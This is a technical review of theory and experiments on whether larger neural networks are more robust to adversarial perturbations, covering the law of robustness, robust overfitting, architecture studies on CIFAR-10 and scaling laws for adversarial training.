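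Peter's extension lies between these cases and covers inputs with heavier tails than a normal distribution, such as coordinates with a Laplace distribution. The original bound still holds when p times a logarithmic factor is below 61n. For much larger models, the proof gives only the weaker bound n√d/p, so reaching an L near 1 might take n√d parameters instead of nd. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, that is 2.8 million instead of 154 million. Peter shows that the weaker bound is correct for some Laplace-distributed inputs, but the proof covers only models with an enormous number of parameters per example.

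The sparse inputs for which thresholding works well are also poorly concentrated. In the example with 10,000 features, each coordinate equals 0.2 or −0.2 in 0.25% of inputs. With c = 1, isoperimetry would limit the probability of values that large to at most 2·exp(−200). Isoperimetry holds only if c is at least 30, and since the law divides d by c, the number of parameters needed for a smooth fit falls by a factor of at least 30.

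### From smooth scores to classifiers

Bubeck and Sellke measured training error with squared error, but also gave a version of their law for other losses that change smoothly with the prediction. Das, Batra and Srivastava later extended the law to Bregman divergences. More, Das and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Order Matter* that this family covers common classification losses.

A different loss doesn't solve a more basic problem. Multiplying a score by ten multiplies L by ten but changes no predicted label, so L on its own says little about a classifier. Von Berg and colleagues replace it with class stability, the average l2 distance from an input to the nearest point that gets a different label. They prove that if a finite class of classifiers fits its training labels noticeably better than any of its members can predict new ones, the class stability of the fitted classifier is at most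 of order

√(cp/(nd))

where p is now the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the class and is at least n. There is also a floor of order √(c/d), below which the bound never falls. A class stability that doesn't shrink as d grows would again require p to be about nd. For infinite classes they prove a similar result about the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant, which can't exceed the class stability.

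For many classifiers, isoperimetry alone gives an equally strong limit. Suppose a classifier assigns each label to half of the inputs. The signed distance to its decision boundary changes by at most 1 when the input moves by 1, so isoperimetry keeps it within order √(c/d) of its mean, and the even split keeps that mean near zero. With c = 1 and 3,072 dimensions, the class stability is below 0.08 however many parameters the model has. The new law can give a stronger limit only when a classifier gives the same label to nearly all inputs, or to nearly all inputs from one component of a mixture.

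Class stability also differs from robust error. An average distance of 0.5 could mean that half the inputs are 0.99 from the boundary and the other half 0.01. The average also includes inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so class stability and robust error can both be high.

Von Berg and colleagues tested whether class stability rises with width. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, until training accuracy reached at least 99%. They then searched for the smallest l2 perturbation that changed each test prediction. On CIFAR-10, stability rose with width in both fully connected and convolutional networks. On MNIST, it rose steadily in networks with four hidden layers, and it also rose in networks whose units can only be on or off.

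Stability did not always rise with width. In the eight-layer MNIST networks, it fell at first as width increased. Von Berg and colleagues traced this to training time, because the narrow networks had needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% and the widest only two. When every network trained for seven passes, stability rose with width throughout. On artificial, normally distributed inputs with a small variance, stability rose with width and then levelled off. With a larger variance, and so weaker concentration, the widest networks were less stable than narrower ones.

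The main trend is evidence that wider networks can have more distant decision boundaries without adversarial training. It is less clear that the law explains this trend. The experiments on images added no label noise. The largest four-layer CIFAR-10 network had about 19 million parameters, well short of nd, so the experiments did not test the predicted threshold. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was around 50%, so about half of the measured distances came from incorrect predictions. The attacks may also have missed smaller perturbations, which would make the measured distances too large. Von Berg and colleagues call their estimates conservative because they recorded a distance of 2 whenever every attack failed, but that does not correct for missing smaller perturbations.

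### What a smooth fit implies for robust error

Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee a smooth fit. According to Peter's summary, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) compared two simplified networks. In a random features model, where the first layer keeps its random weights and training adjusts only the output weights, the fitted function was not robust at any size. In neural tangent kernel models with an even activation function (the same output for t and −t), the fit became robust once p reached about nd, as the law would suggest. Models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ in robustness, depending on which parameters training can use. ReLU is not an even function, so the positive result doesn't cover the ReLU networks that Wang and colleagues proved fragile, whose weights stay near their starting values.

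The requirement also disappears when there is no noise to fit. If a linear function determines every label with a clear margin, d parameters are enough to fit any number of examples smoothly. Even with noisy labels, a model can avoid the law if training stops before its training error falls below the noise level, as Bubeck and Sellke point out. Prach and Lampert's networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training set robustly, but that set contains little label noise. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of labels in widely used datasets are wrong, so the law is relevant to real data, but mainly for the last few per cent of training accuracy.

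Robustness at a particular radius may require far less smoothness than L = 1. A fit with scores of ±1 withstands perturbations of radius r if L is 1/r, and the law then requires only about ndr² parameters. CIFAR-10 images typically differ from their average by an l2 distance of about 14. Rescaling the images to make this distance 1 reduces the usual l2 radius of 0.5 to 0.036, so ndr² is about 200,000, or four parameters per training example. Robust CIFAR-10 networks have tens of millions of parameters. Even if the law's assumptions held exactly for photographs, it would not explain why making a network of that size larger should improve its robustness.

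The law can even be read as a warning that larger models may overfit. Bubeck and Sellke restate it as a limit on overfitting. For functions with Lipschitz constant L, training and test error differ by at most about L√(p/(nd)), plus terms that shrink as n grows. No model's expected test error is below the noise level, so while this limit is small, no smooth function in the class can fit the noise. Once a model has enough parameters to make a smooth fit possible, the limit is therefore too large to rule out overfitting.

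Bubeck and Sellke left the relation between training error, smoothness and robust test error as an open problem. More and colleagues tried to connect them. If a function has Lipschitz constant L and mean squared training error R, its training error under perturbations of radius r is at most (√R + Lr)². Its robust test error is at least σ², so the gap between the two is at least

σ² − (√R + Lr)²

With 5% of labels flipped and a perfect fit (R = 0), this is 0.19 − L²r², which is positive when Lr is below 0.44. A smooth function that memorises noise therefore looks more robust on its training data than it is on new data. But the inequality uses only the fact that no predictor can have a test error below σ², so it doesn't show how much the robust test error exceeds σ² or whether a smaller L would reduce it.

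From this gap, More and colleagues derive lower bounds on L. For all smooth functions together, they recover the n^(1/d) bound of Wu and colleagues. When they restrict the set to functions with small robust loss, the bound depends on the radius, and for a fixed radius it levels off as n grows. They take this as a sign that the order of L changes at the local scale. However, the functions in the restricted set also fit below the noise level, so the n^(1/d) bound still applies to them, and the levelling off reflects a weaker proof. Neither bound contains the number of parameters, and the paper reports no experiments, so it does not show that a smooth fit leads to low robust error on new inputs.

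## When does extra capacity make robustness worse?

A model needs many parameters to fit noisy labels smoothly, but it may be more robust if it doesn't fit them at all. In some simple models, extra parameters raise robust error even under adversarial training, and fitting the training data exactly can raise it even when every label is correct.

### More random features

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, calculated how robustness changes with the number of units in a two-layer network that predicts a number instead of a class:

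f(x) = θ₁σ(w₁·x) + … + θ_N σ(w_N·x)

The first-layer weights w are fixed random directions, and training adjusts only the N output weights θ. The activation σ is a ReLU shifted to have an average output of zero. Inputs are normally distributed in d dimensions, and the target is β·x plus noise of variance τ², where β has length 1. Training minimises the squared error under l2 perturbations of radius r. The theorem applies in the limit where N, d and the number of examples n grow in proportion, but simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 matched it closely.

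In that limit, the squared error under attack on new inputs is

s² + 1.6·r·g·s + r²g²

where s² is the squared error without an attack and g is the length of the network's gradient. The attack adds about rg to the size of every error. Finding s and g takes a numerical optimization over five variables.

Without an attack, the error follows a "double descent" curve as N grows. It falls, rises to a peak where the network can just fit every example, and then falls again, reaching its lowest value in infinitely wide networks. Attacks change this picture:

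- With no label noise, n = 3d and radii up to 0.5, the best network has a finite size, somewhat above N = n. Larger networks do worse.
- At radius 0.1, with 100 or 1,000 examples per dimension, Hassani and Javanmard show a case in which the error rises with N over the whole range they plot.
- At radii of 1 and above, the error rises to a peak and then falls, but it never drops below the error of a model that always predicts zero.

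The results at small radii are better evidence of harm than the result at large radii. At radius 1, an attacker can change the true value β·x by one standard deviation. With τ² = 0.5, even the true function then has a squared error of 2.6 under attack, compared with 1.5 for always predicting zero.

The formula suggests that the harm arises because adversarial training underestimates the middle term, 1.6rgs, and so produces too steep a function. The gradient length g is about the same on training inputs as on new ones, but the error s is smaller on training inputs because the network has partly fitted their noise. The problem remains with noise-free labels, because N random units can't represent β·x exactly and the part they miss (about 14% of the target's variance when N = 3d) acts like noise.

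This is a strong case against the claim that larger models are always more robust, but it concerns a task where larger models have little benefit. The target is linear, so a nonlinear function class has no advantage, and the hidden units can't align with useful features during training.

### Exact fits to noise-free data

In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) studied linear models with exact labels. In their regression task, the target is θ\*·x, where θ\* has length 1. They allow only perturbations perpendicular to θ\*, which leave the target unchanged. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖θ‖₂² to the training error, and as λ approaches zero, its solution approaches the shortest weight vector that fits every example.

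The formula for the error under attack is the same as before, except that g is now the length of the part of the learned weights perpendicular to θ\*. The table shows the results for data with four dimensions per training example and an l2 radius of 0.4.

| Ridge penalty λ | Squared error without attack | g | Squared error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact fit) | 0.75 | 0.43 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
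| 3 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Infinite (always predict zero) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without an attack, the exact fit has the lowest error, but under attack it does worse than predicting zero. Its weights contain only a quarter of θ\*, plus a perpendicular part of length 0.43. A moderate penalty shrinks the perpendicular part faster than it increases the error along θ\*. This raises the total error without an attack but helps under attack, because an attack exploits only the perpendicular part.

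For classification, Donhauser and colleagues used a sparse ground truth: the label is the sign of a single coordinate, x₁. They adversarially trained linear classifiers on 1,000 examples in 8,000 dimensions, with an l-infinity radius of 0.1. Lowering the ridge penalty well below the level at which the classifier withstood every attack on its training examples substantially raised its robust error on new inputs. Running gradient descent for longer had the same effect.

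With a vanishing penalty, training maximises the smallest margin among the training examples. The true classifier has a small minimum margin because, among 1,000 examples, the smallest value of |x₁| is typically about 0.001. In 8,000 dimensions, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, so a classifier can raise its smallest margin by adding a little of every example to its weights. This spreads weight over thousands of irrelevant coordinates and raises the l1 norm of the weights, which determines how far an l-infinity attack can move the score. A larger penalty favours a large average margin, which the true classifier has. Donhauser and colleagues support this explanation with simulations but call it a conjecture.

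Flipping some training labels lowered the unpenalised classifier's robust error, because it made an exact fit impossible. A well-chosen penalty lowered it more.

In this setting, unlike in Allen-Zhu and Li's sparse model, a linear classifier with one nonzero weight is already as robust as possible, so making the other 7,999 weights nonzero can only reduce its robustness.

In a linear model, the number of parameters equals the input dimension, so these results can't separate the effect of a larger model from the effect of less data per dimension. They also apply only to particular exact fits, and *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) notes that earlier negative results leave open whether other interpolating methods could be more robust. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved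 that some overparameterized networks fit adversarial training data almost perfectly and still have low robust error on new inputs, provided the data are clean and well separated and the perturbation radius is suitable. Their proof constructs such networks but doesn't show that training finds them.

Tuning may remove much of the harm from extra capacity. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) analyses robust training with optimally tuned settings. As the number of parameters grew, two of its three error measures stayed roughly constant and the third fell. The best degree of overparameterization depended on the amount of data.

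### Robustness can require more data than accuracy

A larger model can't supply information that the training data lack. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that a lack of data can limit robustness even on a simple task. The two classes are normal distributions in d dimensions, with opposite means of length about √d and a standard deviation of order d^(1/4) in each coordinate. One training example is enough to reach 1% error on clean inputs, but low error under l-infinity perturbations of radius r takes r²√d examples, up to constants and a logarithmic factor.

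For example, suppose d = 10,000, every coordinate of the mean is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The learner multiplies each training input by its label and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier.

| Training examples | Clean error | Robust error, l-infinity radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.01% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | below 0.01% | 71% |
| 10 | below 0.01% | 0.4% |

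With one example, the noise in the weights makes their l1 norm about four times as large as that of the true mean. The noise mostly cancels on clean inputs, but an attacker can exploit all of it.

Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to every learner, however large its model. An attacker who knows the training examples can compute the best estimate of the class mean and shift each new input by that estimate, against its label. If no coordinate of the estimate exceeds r, this shift is an allowed perturbation. It cancels everything that could be learned from the examples about how the classes differ, so a learner that has seen only those examples can do no better than guess.

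The result changes if the inputs are binary. Schmidt and colleagues' second task is like Nakkiran's first construction, except that the learner doesn't know which sign of each coordinate goes with which label. Linear classifiers again need about √d examples, even at the small radii where they can be robust. Rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 first makes one example enough for any radius below 1. The right nonlinearity therefore reduces the number of examples needed, as well as making a robust classifier possible.

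Schmidt and colleagues tested this on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white. They replaced a network's first layer with two fixed thresholding filters, and the network then needed far fewer examples to become robust. They point out that the original network could have learned these filters, so the change only reduced its capacity. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values are not close to binary, thresholding made no significant difference.

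The clouds in the first task overlap, which might explain why robustness is harder to learn there. But robustness can also be harder to learn when the classes are well separated. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) constructs distributions that some linear classifier separates with a margin at least equal to the attack radius. On these distributions, every learner has an expected robust error of at least order d/n, where d is the input dimension and n is the number of training examples, while the maximum-margin classifier has a clean error of order 1/n. For CIFAR-10's values of d and n, ignoring constants, those rates are 6% and 0.002%. A robust learner has to place the boundary precisely, which requires examples close to the margin.

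If the margin exceeds the attack radius by γ, the robust error can fall to order Δ²/(γ²n), where Δ is the largest distance between two inputs and n is the number of training examples. This rate doesn't depend on the dimension. The amount of data required for robustness therefore depends heavily on γ.

Prach and Lampert proved a much larger gap, in which the number of examples needed for robust learning grows exponentially with the dimension. As in Nakkiran's second construction, the label is a function of random signs, and one extra coordinate reveals it, but an attacker can easily erase that coordinate. For 50,000 training examples, their proof uses 23 dimensions. The 22 random signs have about 4.2 million combinations, a number that doubles with each extra dimension, and the examples cover at most 1.2% of them. On the rest, a learner can only guess once the attacker has erased the revealing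 coordinate, so its robust error averages at least 49.4% across all possible labellings.

The amount of data also matters for photographs. When Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points to certified robust accuracy at an l2 radius of 36/255. Extra computation helped much less. In *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) found that, for a class of visible perturbations, adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy when there is very little data, although it helps when there is enough.

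### Training for too long

Ordinary image networks usually keep improving, or at least don't get worse, as training continues after they fit every training example. But in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that adversarially trained networks' robust error on the test set began to rise soon after the first cut in the learning rate, while their robust error on the training set kept falling. They called this robust overfitting.

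| Data and l-infinity radius | Lowest robust test error during training | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The damage on the three smaller datasets was less under l2 attacks. On CIFAR-10 at radius 128/255, robust error rose from 28.4% to 31.1%.

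Rice and colleagues used the test set to find the lowest error, which could exaggerate the benefit of stopping early. When they instead chose the stopping point with 1,000 held-out training images, a ResNet-18 reached a robust error of 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% at its best point. With early stopping, plain adversarial training also matched TRADES, a newer method whose reported advantage had depended on stopping early.

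Penalties on large weights and standard ways of altering the training images did no better than early stopping. Only extra data clearly helped. Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier reduced the lowest robust error to 40.2%. This fits the theorems on sample size, since a network that can fit 50,000 images robustly may still have too few examples to learn from.

Rice and colleagues trained WideResNets of many widths and found robust overfitting at every size, with a large gap between the best and final robust errors. Since even the smaller networks overfitted, excess capacity is probably not the main cause. As width increased, the final error followed a double descent curve, but the lowest error during training kept falling, so larger networks were still more robust. Greater width therefore did not do the harm that longer training did in these experiments, although both make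 it easier to fit the training set.

Some recent theory reproduces the effect of long training. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Fu and Wang that prolonged adversarial training eventually makes networks in the neural tangent kernel regime less robust.

### Width, depth and initialization

Theorists have reached conflicting conclusions about network shape. Two analyses from 2021 concluded that greater width makes networks in the neural tangent kernel regime less robust, while the law of robustness suggests the opposite. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, tried to reconcile them. They bounded the average change in a network's output under a random perturbation, relative to the perturbation's size. For a ReLU network with L layers, width m, d inputs and o outputs, the bound under a standard starting scheme called He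 initialization is of order

√(L³m/d) · exp(−m/L³) + √(o/d)

The first term grows with width until m = L³/2, which is about 60 units for five layers and 500 for ten. It then shrinks towards zero, so the bound approaches a constant. According to this bound, extra width makes robustness worse at first, then improves it, and eventually makes no difference.

The effect of depth depends on the starting weights. Under He initialization, the bound grows with depth. LeCun initialization gives the hidden layers' weights half the variance that He initialization does. This multiplies the bound by 0.71^(L−2) for a network with L layers, or about 1/16 for ten layers, so depth appears to improve robustness. Zhu and colleagues found that width improves robustness under several initializations in two-layer networks whose weights move far from their starting values.

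These results are weak evidence about adversarial perturbations, because a network can tolerate random changes and still be fragile under changes chosen to fool it, and because an upper bound may not rise and fall with the true value. The benefit of depth under LeCun initialization may also come partly from scale. At the start of training, each layer shrinks both the signal and the perturbations by a factor of 0.71, and rescaling a network's outputs does not change its decisions.

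### Removing weights

If excess capacity makes networks fragile, removing weights should make them more robust. In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo and colleagues (2018) found that networks with many weights set to zero were more robust than dense ones to both l2 and l-infinity attacks, until pruning damaged the network's capacity. *Recent Advances in Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) adds that over-pruned networks can be more vulnerable than the dense originals.

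Guo and colleagues note that some linear models respond differently under the l-infinity and l2 norms. The classifier that sums 100 equally weak coordinates, each with mean 0.3y, shows how this can happen. Removing 75 of them cuts the average score from 30 to 7.5 and the l1 norm of the weights from 100 to 25, so the l-infinity radius that flips a typical input stays at 0.3. The l2 norm of the weights falls only from 10 to 5, so the corresponding l2 radius falls from 3 to 1.5.

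Pruning may also limit overfitting. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) reports that adversarially trained dense networks have much higher robust accuracy on training images than on test images. Training with suitable sparsity significantly reduced this gap while keeping robust accuracy competitive.

The pattern of the remaining weights matters as well as their number. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that are easy to compress because a few neurons, or a few directions in each layer, carry most of the weight. Suppose a layer stretches its input by a factor of 1 along each of 100 perpendicular directions. If the same total squared weight were split equally among only four directions, the layer would stretch an l2 perturbation along any of them by a factor of 5.

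Barsbey and colleagues found that compressible networks were more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations across several datasets and architectures, and that adversarial training did not remove the weakness. But a compressible network can have as many parameters as any other, so this is evidence about how a network's weights are distributed, not about its size.

Sparse weights are also different from a sparse signal, which is a property of the inputs. In the example with 10,000 features, ordinary training gives each neuron a weight of about 1 on its own feature and 0.0025 on every other. If each feature is one input coordinate, pruning the small weights would remove only the mixture of other features and raise the smallest successful l-infinity perturbation from 0.0003 to 0.008. If each feature is instead spread over all 10,000 coordinates, a neuron that responds only to its own feature has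 10,000 weights of size 0.01. Mixing in the other features changes those weights only slightly, so pruning can't remove the mixture without also destroying the neuron's own feature.

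## Are larger image classifiers more robust in experiments?

In experiments, the effect of a network's size on its robustness depends on whether it had ordinary or adversarial training, and on how strong the attack was.

### The first capacity experiments

Mądry and colleagues ran the experiments behind the view that robustness needs capacity. On MNIST, they started with a tiny convolutional network with two filters in its first layer, four in its second and a hidden layer of eight units. They repeatedly doubled its size and attacked each version at an l-infinity radius of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, they compared a residual network with a version with layers up to ten times as wide, attacking both at a radius of 8/255.

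After ordinary training, the larger networks were significantly more robust to one-step attacks, but still fragile at larger radii. An ordinarily trained MNIST network with 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 hidden units classified 99.2% of clean images correctly, but only 6.4% under a one-step attack of radius 0.3.

Stronger attacks can also make the benefit of capacity disappear. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) describes tests on a seven-layer network with increasing numbers of filters. Wider versions resisted attacks transferred from other networks better, but they were no more robust to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a perturbation by numerical optimization.

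The smallest networks failed to learn an accurate classifier when trained adversarially with PGD, although ordinary training of the same networks succeeded. Mądry and colleagues explain that training a small network to fit perturbed images reduces its accuracy on clean ones. As capacity grew, the training loss on perturbed images fell. The wide CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack.

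A small robust network could exist despite this failure. On MNIST, a small network behind thresholding filters like those of Schmidt and colleagues should be almost as accurate under an attack of radius 0.1 as on clean images. Gradient descent may have been unable to find such a solution with so few units, in which case extra capacity helped with training rather than with what the network could represent.

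*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) disputes the advice to increase capacity, arguing that the networks Mądry and colleagues published did not use the capacity they already had. It describes surplus capacity as a liability.

### Wider networks and stronger regularization

Two papers from 2021 questioned whether capacity helps adversarial training. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues separated the two conditions an image must meet to count towards robust accuracy. The network must classify the image correctly, and no perturbation within the radius may change the predicted label. They call the share of images that meet the second condition "perturbation stability".

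Adversarial training can balance the two by minimising

loss on clean images + λ × (increase in loss under attack)

A larger λ puts more weight on stability. TRADES uses a similar objective, whose second term measures how far an attack moves the network's predicted probabilities. Wu and colleagues used TRADES to train 34-layer WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at l-infinity radius 8/255. The number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width, so the width-10 network, with 46 million parameters, is about 100 times larger than the width-1 network.

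The last column of the table is the difference between stability and robust accuracy.

| λ | Width | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy | Stable but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% | 21.52% |
| 6 | 5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% | 13.82% |
| 6 | 10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% | 13.07% |
| 18 | 1 | 70.13% | 74.63% | 47.02% | 27.61% |
| 18 | 5 | 79.97% | 73.77% | 55.43% | 18.34% |
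| 18 | 10 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% | 15.61% |

At λ = 6, the usual setting, stability fell as width grew, and robust accuracy stopped improving after width 5. Wu and colleagues conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbations and need a larger λ. The best values of λ they found for the three widths were 9, 12 and 18, which gave robust accuracies of 48.01%, 55.61% and 56.43%.

The fall in stability is weak evidence of fragility, because stability also counts wrong answers that an attack can't change. Between widths 1 and 10 at λ = 6, robust accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points, but stability fell by 2.1 points because stable wrong answers fell by 8.5. The share of correctly classified images that withstood the attack rose slightly, from 62.7% to 63.8%. Between widths 5 and 10, this share fell slightly, from 64.5% to 63.8%.

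To explain the drop in stability, Wu and colleagues proved that the gradient of the loss is at most of order √m for a network of width m whose weights stay near their random starting values. This is an upper limit, so it doesn't show that wider networks must have larger gradients. But they also estimated the largest gradients around training images during adversarial training, and these were generally larger in the wider networks.

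The gains from a larger λ also held under AutoAttack, a stronger test. A network of width 10 reached 54.73% accuracy when λ was adjusted to the width during training, compared with 53.08% for the standard version. With extra unlabelled images, widening a 28-layer network from 10 to 20 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 60.02% to 61.84%. These results support tuning training to the size of the network, and are consistent with the finding that larger networks are more robust after such tuning.

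### Where to put the parameters

The other 2021 paper, *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* by Huang, Wang and colleagues, examined how capacity is distributed across a network's stages. A standard 34-layer WideResNet has three stages, each with five blocks of layers. Huang and colleagues gave each stage one, three, five, seven or nine blocks, in every combination, for a total of 125 networks. They trained all of them adversarially on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at l-infinity radius 8/255.

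Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than others with 20 million. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy varied by about 6 percentage points. The most robust network, which had nine, seven and one blocks, had 22 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 54.03%. The standard network ranked 45th, with 46 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 51.43%.

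Robustness fell when Huang and colleagues removed blocks from either of the first two stages and rose when they removed blocks from the last. Reducing the last stage's width from 10 to 4 also raised robust accuracy, from 52.04% to 54.28%, and cut the network from 46 to 17 million parameters. But removing the last stage completely made the network about 2 points less robust than the standard one.

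Parameter count is a poor guide to robustness here because most of the parameters are in the last stage, where capacity helped least. Narrowing that stage from width 10 to width 2 removes 73% of the network's parameters.

Once the network had better proportions, making it larger improved its robustness again. Huang and colleagues scaled its three widths together, keeping them in the ratio 10:10:4.

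| Widths of the three stages | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 1.1 million | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.3 million | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 10, 10, 4 | 17.1 million | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 15, 15, 6 | 38.3 million | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 20, 20, 8 | 68.1 million | 88.12% | 55.35% |

The gains shrink quickly. The last fourfold increase in parameters added 0.36 points, less than the 0.71-point difference between the two reported results for the 10, 10, 4 network.

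Huang and colleagues explain their results with an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a network with random weights. Each layer multiplies the bound by (√h + √h′)σ, where h and h′ are the widths on either side of it and σ is the standard deviation of its weights. They conclude that wider and deeper networks are less stable. But under He initialization, σ is √(2/h), so with equal widths each layer contributes a factor of 2√2, whatever its width. The bound then grows with depth but not with width. Their measurements are better evidence. Narrowing the last stage reduced the largest change in output that PGD could cause, relative to the size of the perturbation.

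Architecture can matter more than size. A DenseNet with 7 million parameters reached 50.34% robust accuracy under AutoAttack after standard adversarial training, while a WideResNet with 66 million reached 49.18%.

The two papers are therefore consistent with greater capacity improving robustness, provided that the training suits the network's size and the added parameters go where they are useful. Rice and colleagues likewise found that wider networks had a lower robust error at their best point in training, despite robust overfitting.

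The amount of training data probably limited robustness more than network size did in these experiments. When Huang and colleagues added 500,000 images and used a training method designed for them, the accuracy of their reshaped 68-million-parameter network under AutoAttack rose from 50.03% to 61.56%. Neither paper reports a gain close to that from changing the size of a network already this large.

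### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effects of model size and data together. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images similar to those in CIFAR-10. They used TRADES for training, with attacks of l-infinity radius 8/255, and tested the models with 40 steps of PGD, which gives accuracies about 1 percentage point higher than AutoAttack does.

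They also varied the quality of the images, measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. This compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value is better. Their generators ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training images, the formula they fitted for the test loss is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89(1 + FID)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48(1 + FID)^0.16

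The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks with more data. The last term depends only on the quality of the images, so neither a larger network nor more data can reduce it. The loss L combines performance on clean and perturbed images, but it closely tracks robust accuracy, which is approximately 1.26 − 0.75L.

The table applies these formulas with unrounded coefficients. All rows except the last use the quality of the best generator.

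| Parameters | Training images | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 10 million | 58% |
| 60 million | 10 million | 63% |
| 316 million | 10 million | 65% |
| 316 million | 100 million | 71% |
| 3.16 billion | 100 million | 73% |
| 3.16 billion | 1 billion | 76% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 84% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited, with perfect quality | 90% |

Multiplying the number of parameters by ten removes about 42% of the size-dependent part of the loss. This raises robust accuracy by 5 percentage points when the network starts at 6 million parameters and by 2 when it starts at 316 million. At that larger size, adding data helps about as much as adding parameters, or slightly more.

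Small networks trained on a lot of data did worse than the formula predicts, so Bartoldson and colleagues left out networks with fewer than 100 million parameters when they trained on more than 10 million good images. This fits Prach and Lampert's expectation that larger models would help once there was far more training data.

Making a network larger without using more computation to train it can make it less robust. A step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step, because the attack requires the equivalent of about 21 forward passes through the network. Each pass takes more computation in a larger network, so the same total covers fewer images. The previous record network had 267 million parameters and an AutoAttack accuracy of 70.69%. With the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images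 and reached 71.59%. For high-quality images, their fits suggest increasing model size and data at about the same rate.

Their best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, some of them repeated. Its accuracy was 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. The formula gives about 74% under AutoAttack for a network and dataset of this size, so the formula was still accurate slightly beyond the range used to fit it.

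Extrapolating much further is riskier. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with perfect images, matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. That is about 700 million times the computation of their best run. By their formula, which assumes the same architecture and training method, the best use of that computation would be to train a network with about 3 trillion parameters on 45 trillion images. They conclude that better methods are needed because scaling alone would be impractical.

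Other researchers have reported weaker links between scale and robustness. A later paper cites *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti et al., 2023) as showing only a small correlation between robustness and either parameter count or computation. Bartoldson and colleagues describe such work as smaller and note that its predictions do not change with data quality. Robustness could still rise steadily with size when nothing else changes, because differences in architecture, data and training can hide the effect when different models are compared.

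### When the attack changes what people see

Because the predicted ceiling was 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether a perfect score is possible. They took the 2,629 test images on which their best network failed under AutoAttack. Three members of their team and GPT-4 classified the perturbed versions, and the three people also classified the originals.

On average, people gave the original label to about 64% of the perturbed images, and GPT-4 gave it to 44%. If people classified the other 7,371 test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%.

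Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the perturbed images invalid, meaning that they no longer matched their labels. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four classifiers gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most people chose the same wrong class as the network. For example, an attack could make a horse look like a dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

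| | All images | Without invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated human average | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Invalid images, whose original labels no longer fit after the attack, limit the accuracy any classifier can achieve on this test. If an attack has changed a horse into a dog, a network that classifies the image as a dog has not necessarily made a mistake, and more capacity would not help it recover the original label. This can happen despite the distance Yang and colleagues measured between classes, because two training images with different labels can be far apart even though a much smaller change to one of them alters what people see.

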